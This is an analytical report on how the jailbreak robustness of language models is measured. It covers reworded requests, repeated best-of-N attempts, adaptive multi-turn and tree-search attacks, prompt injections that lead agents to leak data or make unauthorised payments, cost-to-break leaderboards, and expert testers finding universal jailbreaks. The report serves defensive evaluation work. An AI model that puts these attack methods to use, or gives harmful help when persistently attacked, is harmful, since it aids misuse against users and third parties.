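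The experiment covered 309 harmful requests and 25 ordinary paraphrases of each. Paraphrasing often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. A tester who tried each wording once would still have had about a four in five chance of seeing a refusal or harmless answer to that paraphrase. Testing each wording only once therefore misses many of the changes that rewording causes.

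### Is it still the same request?

A reworded request is a fair test only if it still asks for the same thing. The response also has to be useful to someone with the original aim, the grader has to judge it correctly, and the change in refusals has to be due to more than chance. Some studies checked these conditions much more thoroughly than others.

| Study | Same request? | Who judged the responses? | Could it be chance? |
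|---|---|---|---|
| Heverin | Intended, but some versions ask for less detail | Heverin, by hand | No repeats of the original wording described |
| Zhou and colleagues | A model compared each version with the original | A model, checked against a person and a second model | Repeated the original wording five times on two models |
| Galisai and colleagues | No separate check described | Three models by majority, with people for unclear cases | No repeats described |
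| Aziz and colleagues | Same set of prompts in every language | A model, checked by people on 600 examples | One response per prompt |
| Angell and colleagues | The researchers' own reading | A trained classifier | Estimated probabilities from many samples |

Heverin's experiment is most open to the first objection. Two of its five kinds of rewording ask for a more abstract or non-operational answer. A model that refuses to write ransomware but explains in general terms how it works may be responding sensibly to a milder request. Heverin counts such an explanation as an escape if someone could misuse it, so the share of requests with an escape may count some answers that OpenAI would consider safe completions.

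Zhou and colleagues checked most directly whether rewording a request preserved its aim, using a model as the grader. It graded the aim as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. When they excluded the versions that had lost the aim, the share of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro helped with at least once fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the shares for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change. The same model also graded harm, so a second grader would make this check stronger.

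Rewording that changes a request's meaning can also make a model look safer. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful help with 18.9% of the original requests and 6.8% of the indirect questions. Some of that drop probably occurred because the rewording made some questions too abstract to call for harmful detail.

The usefulness of an answer is hardest to establish when the request has been translated or disguised. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals, so a muddled answer in Khmer could count as a failure to refuse even if it helped nobody. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it contained operationally useful content, which is one reason to take the smaller effects they found seriously.

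The grading is the weakest part of the humanities test. Galisai and colleagues told the graders to mark a response as unsafe whenever they were uncertain. The printed instructions also include the response but not the request, so the graders could not check whether the response served the original aim. The same rule applied to the original requests, but it probably mattered less there, because a plain refusal is easier to grade than a long interpretation of an invented text. The true rate of unsafe responses to disguised requests may therefore be below 55%. But the same graders marked only 9.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses as unsafe, so they did not treat every interpretation as harmful.

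Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of all 370 requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times, at a setting that makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible. The wording of the responses often changed, but no request went from a safe response to an unsafe one. When the requests were reworded, 9.2% did so on GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% on DeepSeek-V3, so on these two models the changes came from the new wording rather than chance. Chatbots normally run with more randomness, which would add further failures.

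## What happens when the attacker tries more than once

Most refusal rates come from tests that send each prompt once. A person who gets a refusal can send the same request again, and a later attempt may succeed.

### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and gives harmful help the other 10%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of two refusals in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance of ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting harmful help at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

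chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails on a small fraction *p* of attempts, an attacker who makes 1/*p* attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. That means 100 attempts if the model fails once in 100, and 1,000 if it fails once in 1,000.

The formula is correct for a single request with a fixed *p*. But the refusal rate in a model card is an average over many requests, and putting that average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

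### Three models that refuse 90% of the time

Imagine three models with a refusal rate of 90%, whose non-refusals are all harmful:

- The uniform model has a 10% chance of failing on every request.
- The all-or-nothing model always fails on a tenth of the requests and never fails on the rest.
- The mixed model fails often on a few requests, occasionally on some others, and almost never on most. Its failure probabilities follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution.

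The table shows the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 19% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| All-or-nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mixed | 10% | 14.5% | 26% | 41% |

A Beta distribution describes how a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, varies from case to case. Its parameters, α and β, set the average, α/(α + β), and the spread. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average failure probability is 10%, but hardly any request is near it. About half the requests have a failure probability below one in 1,000, while about 8% have one above 50%.

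The 26% comes from following an attacker through a series of refusals. Each refusal is evidence that the request is one of the harder ones, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds goes down. For this distribution, the chance on attempt *k*, after nothing but refusals, is 0.1/*k*. That is 10% on the first attempt, 5% on the second and 1% on the tenth. The share of requests that withstand all ten attempts is therefore

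(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × … × (1 − 0.1/10) ≈ 0.74

which leaves 26% on which the attacker succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, prove the general version. The share of requests that withstand *n* attempts is

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *n*) ÷ [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *n*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

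The uniform and all-or-nothing models are the two extremes. If a model fails on average with probability *p*, and the attempts on each request are independent, the attack success rate after *n* attempts is between *p* and 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 90% refusal rate could therefore have an attack success rate anywhere from 10% to 65% after ten attempts. Heverin's results for reworded requests also fell between the two extremes.

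A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the three models, because each would refuse about 900 of 1,000 prompts. Two attempts per request would be enough to distinguish them.

### Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some developers publish results for several attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against this late-2025 model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

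These failure rates come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, not from ordinary harmful requests. Gray Swan collected attacks from a public arena where thousands of experts had tried to break models, then selected those that worked on several models. Anthropic reports the benchmark in two charts. One covers only indirect prompt injection, where the attack is hidden in material the model reads. The other also covers jailbreaks and direct injection, where the attacker talks to the model. The Decoder describes the figures only as results for prompt injection, so they could come from either chart. Some of the attacks are meant to produce prohibited content, and others to make an agent reveal confidential data, pursue a different goal or carry out a forbidden action such as an unauthorised payment.

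If every target had the same 4.7% chance of failing on each attempt, the formula would predict that 38% fail within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported rate after ten attempts is close to that, at 33.6%, but the rate after 100 is far lower, at 63%. More than a third of the targets withstood all 100 attempts, which would be very unlikely if they were all equally vulnerable.

A simple model with two groups of targets fits the figures well. If 37% of the targets never fail and the other 63% fail on 7.5% of attempts, the attack success rate is 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. Under that model, attempts beyond 100 would not help the attacker. But if the apparently safe 37% failed once in 2,000 attempts, the rate would be only about two points higher after 100 attempts, at 65%, and would reach 78% after 1,000. The published figures don't rule out this kind of slow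 growth.

A Beta distribution fitted only to the results for one and ten attempts would predict about 85% after 100. That is more than 20 points above the reported result, even though the distribution allows for differences between targets.

Anthropic's card also includes results from Shade, an automated attacker that can refine its attack between attempts. These tests cover only indirect injection. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

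| Model and setting, without extra safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
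| Sonnet 4.5, computer use, extended thinking | 14.2% | 85.7% | Nearly 100% |

Because the attacker can learn, the results should be higher than the formula predicts, but they are well below the prediction wherever the model failed at all. Differences between the targets must therefore have had a larger effect than anything the attacker learned.

The tests also seem to have few targets. All the published computer-use scores at 200 attempts are multiples of 1/14, and the coding scores are multiples of 1/40. If those are the real sizes of the tests, each computer-use target changes the score by about seven percentage points. A single target could then account for the unexpected rise in Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate after 200 attempts, from 85.7% to 92.9%, when Anthropic added safeguards.

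The results for coding and for the Gray Swan benchmark are easy to mix up. VentureBeat attributed the Gray Swan results of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to coding environments, where Anthropic reported much lower figures.

### OpenAI's worst-case defender success rate

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which attackers adapt during a conversation, and reports the worst-case defender success rate. When an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. One harmful response in 100 attempts therefore counts as a failure, even if the other 99 were safe.

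If the grading is the same, this rate is 100% minus the attack success rate after *n* attempts. For the three imaginary models, it would start at 90%. After ten attempts, it would fall to 35% for the uniform model and 74% for the mixed one, and stay at 90% for the all-or-nothing model.

OpenAI plots how often the model withstands attack against the number of attempts the attacker gets. The left end of the curve shows the rate for a single attempt. A steep drop after that means that many requests have some chance of getting through, while a flat curve means that the failures are concentrated in a few requests or that the model hardly fails at all. Two models can therefore withstand a single attempt equally often but differ widely after many attempts. OpenAI describes Astra's curve as an improvement over earlier models but gives no percentages in the text, so the result is harder to quote than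 the static test's 97.3% or 91.5%. Those higher-looking figures come from an easier task for the model, because the static test counts each prompt separately.

The same card contains a different defender success rate for indirect prompt injection, which OpenAI averages over individual queries. This rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. An average of 99.79% is compatible with a worst-case rate over 100 attempts anywhere from 81% to 99.79%, so a reader who overlooked the word "averaged" could greatly overestimate how well the model withstands a persistent attacker.

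For a separate set of injection attacks from Gray Swan, OpenAI estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The version of Astra tested had safeguards enabled. Inferring the success rate for one attempt from the rate for 15 is as uncertain as the reverse. Astra's 8.5% could come from a single-attempt rate of 0.6%, if all the targets were equally vulnerable, or of 8.5%, if attacks always succeeded against a few targets and never against the rest.

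### How success grows with the number of attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested simple repetition by sending each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench up to 10,000 times, with random changes to spelling and capitalisation. The attack required no knowledge of the model and did not adapt to its answers.

| Model | One plain request | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
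|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | – | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | – | 50% |

These models are now old, and their percentages don't apply to current ones, but the pattern is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 99% of plain requests, yet that rate was a very poor guide to what an attacker with a large budget could get from it. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the eventual successes needed no more than 100 attempts, which cost about $9 per request on GPT-4o.

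Both the random changes to the prompts and the randomness in the model's answers contributed to the attack's success. After 500 attempts, the altered prompts had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repetitions of the original wording, depending on the model. But when the researchers repeated an altered prompt that had worked, it produced harmful help only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

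−log(ASR) ≈ *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the type of input. When the success rate is already high, the left side is close to the share of requests that have not yet got through. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor.

This was puzzling because the formula for repeated attempts predicts a much faster decline. If each attempt on a request has the same chance of success, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks by a constant factor with every attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used the same jailbreak data and found that the formula held for each request taken alone. The average chance of failure across requests fell more slowly because some requests had extremely low chances of success, and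 as the easy ones got through, the hard ones made up more of what was left.

They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only when the density of requests with success probability *p* behaves like *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero. The mixed model meets this condition with *b* = 0.1, so making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by only about a fifth, from 74% after ten attempts to 59% after 100 and 47% after 1,000.

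Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its attack success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on the test prompts as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty. Removing the hardest requests from a test would make the attack success rate climb faster, even with the same model.

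A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), reports that the attack success rate does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had observed a switch to faster, exponential growth at large numbers of attempts, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the datasets. With a list of 159 requests, once there are enough attempts for even the hardest one to get through regularly, no harder requests remain to slow the growth. A larger list would probably contain harder requests and delay the switch.

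### Whether a small test can predict a large budget

Testing every request 10,000 times is expensive, so several groups have tried to forecast the result from fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates, and underestimating the success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

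Feng and colleagues started from 100 attempts per request and predicted the result after 1,000. They counted the successes for each request, fitted a Beta distribution to the counts, and extended the curve from the observed rate:

ASR after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The mean error was 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The parameter α controls how quickly the attacker's success rate grows with more attempts. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of getting through, so extra attempts help less.

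Their results also show why a comparison based on one attempt can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less often than a competing attack on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models could also reverse with more attempts if one fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, grader and dataset, so a forecast for one kind of jailbreak can't be used for another.

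Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled a related problem. A developer may test a few hundred prompts before release, but users will send billions. Each prompt has its own probability *pᵢ* of producing the harmful behaviour, and the chance of at least one failure when each is sent once is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

The chance that at least one prompt gets past a model's refusals can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to. If an attacker sends 100,000 prompts, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

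The researchers used a Claude model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To forecast, they estimated the failure probability of each prompt in a small sample and kept the ten highest. After a double logarithmic transformation, these values should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives an estimate for prompts too rare to appear in the sample, such as the worst one in 90,000.

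Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming failure, but a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less compute than judging whole responses but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the researchers checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer, and the forecasts remained accurate.

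These three forecasting methods work best when the large test resembles the small one. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and assumed that the prompts in use would come from the same distribution as those in the test. The methods also need more than a single pass-or-fail result for each prompt. The usual refusal rate in a model card doesn't provide that, so extrapolating from it requires guessing how the failures are distributed.

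### When the grader gets many chances too

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the attack success rate in a test with one attempt per request. But if a test makes 1,000 attempts per request and counts any flagged response as a success, the grader will wrongly record a success on 63% of the requests that the model never helped with. With a false alarm rate of 3%, 100 attempts would be enough to raise that share to 95%.

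Hughes and colleagues therefore read every response that their grader had flagged. This removed false successes but created a smaller problem, because the program had already stopped working on those requests at the false alarm and never made the remaining attempts. The researchers think this is why the success rates for two of their models appeared to level off.

Feng and colleagues instead treat the grader's verdict as part of each attempt. Their method can therefore predict very accurately what a grader would report after 1,000 attempts, including the grader's mistakes. A low forecasting error is not evidence that the responses a grader would count as harmful are actually harmful.

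### Bans and rate limits

One objection to these tests is that no real attacker gets 10,000 attempts. Companies limit how quickly an account can send messages, and someone who sends the same forbidden request hundreds of times is easy to notice. OpenAI can also switch a flagged account to Astra's stricter refusal policy, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed. The formula, which assumes *p* stays the same, would then overstate the risk.

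A ban can make a large difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. If *c* is the chance of a ban after a failure, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*]

or about 17%. Without bans, 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. But an attacker who can open five accounts, and whom the company doesn't recognise, is back to 60%. The protection depends on how hard it is to get new accounts as well as how quickly the company closes old ones.

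Bans also come too late for attacks that succeed within a few attempts, and they don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They are least relevant to indirect prompt injection, which Anthropic tested with up to 200 attempts. Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. The attempts then come from many innocent users' accounts, and the attacker may not have an account to ban.

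## What happens when the attacker adapts over a conversation

A static test leaves out what a person can do after a refusal, which is to read it and change the next message.

Suppose the bookshop tests its chatbot with a list of 100 jailbreaks. The chatbot refuses the first one but offers to discuss the characters, and the tester moves on to the second. A customer who got the same reply might ask about the characters one by one and notice which of them the chatbot avoids. A fixed list can't test for this, because each of the customer's questions depends on the chatbot's previous answer.

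A multi-turn test is still static if the tester sends the same scripted follow-ups whatever the model says. An attacker can adapt without holding a multi-turn conversation, by reading each refusal and starting again with a better prompt.

Training a model against known attacks can greatly improve its static score and still leave it open to an adaptive attacker. If a model falls for 20 of 100 ways to disguise a request, and for only five after more training, its failure rate in a static test that tries each disguise once drops from 20% to 5%. But someone who tries the disguises in random order will still get through, after about 17 attempts on average instead of five. Someone who learns from the refusals will be faster. If each refusal lets them rule out half of the remaining disguises that don't work, only about six of the original 95 are left after four refusals, along with the five that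 work, so the fifth attempt has nearly an even chance of succeeding.

If training teaches the model something general, such as to consider what its answer could be used for, the model might resist disguises it has never seen. OpenAI designed its tests of GPT-6 Astra partly to find out whether that had happened.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The prompts in OpenAI's static jailbreak test target earlier GPT models. In each category, half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training.

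OpenAI publishes one score for both halves together, but that score still limits how high Astra's failure rate on the unfamiliar half can be. If Astra withstood every prompt from the familiar attackers, all its failures were in the unfamiliar half, and its failure rate there was twice the published one. The last column of the table shows this worst case, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, lowest possible score on the unfamiliar half |
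|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 85.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 81.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 89.5% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 90.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Even the lowest figure, 83.0% in cybersecurity, is far above the 59.0% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the whole set. What Astra learned from some attackers therefore helped it against an unfamiliar one. It is less clear how well that learning generalizes, because the unfamiliar attacker had the same target as the others and may have found many of the same weaknesses.

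The multi-turn test is closer to the real problem because its attackers adapt. OpenAI derived these attackers from exercises in which it attacked its own models. It did not use them to train Astra, and it describes them as quite different from the attackers it did use. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI calls "promising evidence of robustness generalization".

That seems fair, and it is better evidence than the static scores, because these attackers could react to Astra's own answers.

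In July, OpenAI described GPT-5.6's results on its multi-turn test as "directional rather than definitive" and said it expected the comparison between models to shift as it improved the test.

### Fixed disguises and automated search

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it used static and adaptive attacks on the same requests. It covered three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks put every request through six fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play. In the adaptive attacks, an open-weight model without safety training read each answer and rewrote the prompt. It either refined its prompts one step at a time or branched into several versions and dropped the weak ones. Another attack rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without reading any answer.

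| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

For Opus 4.8, the tree search looks 50 times as effective as the fixed disguises, partly because each disguise counts as a separate attempt while a whole search, with all its rewrites, counts as one. The disguises succeeded 80 times, so they worked on at most 80 different requests, or 1.0% of the total. Measured per request, the search was at least eight times as effective. Most of the successful searches succeeded within the first one or two refinements.

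Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst on the two attacks that all three faced. Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by then, so a stronger attacker may explain some of the difference. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 in the tree search may reflect how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. The missing replies could be due to blocking classifiers as much as to the model.

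Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to grading errors. The attacker uses a score to decide which prompts to develop, so it gets better at whatever raises the score, including exploiting the grader's mistakes. Franco therefore had five models from different companies rejudge every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four agreed. For step-by-step refinement against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the successes the first grader had flagged. Without the panel, the table would show a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.66%.

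### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

A larger comparison comes from Cisco, which sells security products, including some for AI systems. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. They sent each model 2,006 single adversarial prompts and ran an average of 466 multi-turn attacks on each, in which the attacker could adapt from one turn to the next.

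The table shows the attack success rates for nine of the models. The single-turn rates for the three Amazon Nova models are calculated from the differences that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
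| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

The models rank very differently on the two tests. Nova 2 Lite ranked 12th out of 15 on single prompts but first on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 when the attacker could adapt. A buyer who compared only their single-turn rates would not have seen this difference.

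The report's subtitle describes closed models that "Collapse Under Iterative Pressure", which fits Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast better than the others. Of the 15 models, three more got worse by 19 to 22 points, seven changed by no more than 15 points in either direction, and the three Nova models did much better.

The Nova results show that the tests differ in more than the number of turns. An adaptive attacker can always open with the best single prompt and then continue, so a good one should do at least as well as the fixed list if both tests cover the same requests. Against the Nova models, the adaptive attacker did worse, so the requests, the quality of the attacks or the counting must have differed. Conley and Chang explain that Cisco's team chose the single-turn prompts partly for their high success rate as attacks, which would make that test hard. The same differences probably affect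 the other models' results, so adaptation alone probably doesn't account for the 22-point rise for GPT-5.4.

The multi-turn rates are also less precise than they would be if every attack were independent. Each model's attacks came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks within one conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. Even with independent attacks, the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 would be small enough to arise by chance. The gaps of 40 points or more between the worst models and the best are far too large to be due to chance.

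Conley and Chang's results for Grok 4.1 Fast are easier to interpret because they ran the same tests with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-turn rate from 34.2% to 24.0%, so the setting mattered more against an attacker who adapts. Reasoning may help other models less, but a robustness figure reported without the reasoning setting can be off by a factor of two. This matters when comparing developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic test at different reasoning settings.

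Cisco has a commercial interest in the finding that developers' own safety scores are not enough, and the report suggests that buyers commission independent multi-turn tests if vendors don't publish such results. Conley and Chang do report results that don't fit their headline, but they did not recheck the verdicts on individual attacks, and they leave the grading details to Cisco's wider methodology. This is a real gap, given the drop from 49% to 7.66% in Franco's test.

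### The cost of breaking a model

Another way to describe robustness is by what an attacker would have to spend. The research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard based on this in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and with cyberattacks.

The researchers combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of harm. The cost to break a model is the average amount an attacker would spend on random attacks before finding a universal jailbreak.

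| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The arithmetic behind the cost is roughly as follows. About one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5, so an attacker would try 16 on average. At $58 in total, each try costs a little under $4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would take about 56 tries at $5 each. (Timm and colleagues also correct for attacks that are nearly the same as one another, so these prices are approximate.)

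For the two models that resisted every attack, the figure is a lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 330. The test therefore can't show whether an attacker would need hundreds of tries or would never succeed.

The cost of breaking a model can show differences that a refusal rate doesn't. Timm and colleagues checked how the models handled plain requests in chemistry and explosives, where the outside experts who reviewed the requests had disagreed about some of them. Every model refused nearly all the plain requests. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 would look about equally safe on a plain refusal test in those areas, but it cost about $58 to break Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 to break Claude Fable 5.

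*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, explains that the dollar amounts measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, and are not a market price. The $58 figure is too low because an attacker would first need such tools. But it also assumes that the attacker picks attacks blindly. Of the expert's attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so someone with that experience would usually need only one or two tries.

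The grading probably makes the models look safer than they are. When people checked a sample of 600 replies, the automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology the grader missed 33%, so on average even a perfect attack would fall short of the threshold. This is a reason for caution about the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where its predecessor had 10. The grader evidently misses fewer successes with some attacks than with others, or it would not have found those 10.

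The leaderboard also uses only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out every method that searches against the live model and learns from its answers, because of the expense. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The missing tests therefore matter most for the models with a cost of over $14,000.

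Another security company, F5, reached a similar ranking in August. Claude Fable 5 entered its security leaderboard at the top, and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom (F5, 2026). F5 also sells security products, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one of these models to the other.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in five tests

OpenAI, FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute all tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. Their results show how much a model's apparent safety depends on the attacker.

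| Test | Attacker | Safeguards outside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe biology requests | None | Off | 94.3% safe |
| OpenAI, severe biology jailbreaks | Fixed prompts aimed at earlier GPT models | Off | 10.3% withstood |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | 1,500 fixed attacks | On | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, automated search in cybersecurity | Programs that search for universal jailbreaks | On | Best one solved 10.0% of tasks, then 0% after fixes |
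| UK AI Security Institute | Experts with inside information | On | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round |

The second and third results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI attacked the model alone and scored each prompt separately. FAR.AI attacked the API, where classifiers can also block an answer, and counted only universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on most requests in an area. A model could fail against half of all attacks in FAR.AI's test without having a universal jailbreak.

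OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours for its automated search, then tested the best jailbreak on cybersecurity tasks that require hundreds of steps. With the safeguards off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI improved them. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak, which OpenAI had already studied, and is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block a new one.

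The UK institute's results are the most serious. According to OpenAI, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to then, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of the model's ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

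With cyberattacks, as with biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single successful jailbreak, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns and finding a separate jailbreak for each would take more effort. A jailbreak that lasts through the whole task removes the need for separate ones.

OpenAI's card disclosed that experts who could adapt their attacks needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. In the same month, FAR.AI put the cost of one above $14,000. OpenAI called the model's safeguards its most robust yet, and it may well be right, since FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks failed to produce a universal jailbreak. But a reader who saw only the leaderboard could conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had no practical weakness of this kind.

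### Whether expert testers resemble real attackers

Developers can reasonably reply to results like the UK institute's that hardly anyone who misuses a chatbot has the access these testers had. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its policies, and showed them in real time how its classifiers labelled each message. An outside attacker sees only a refusal or a blocked answer, and often can't tell which safeguard was responsible. The few hours the testers took are therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

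Other government testers have had similar help. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development and to its classifier system. They too found a new universal jailbreak.

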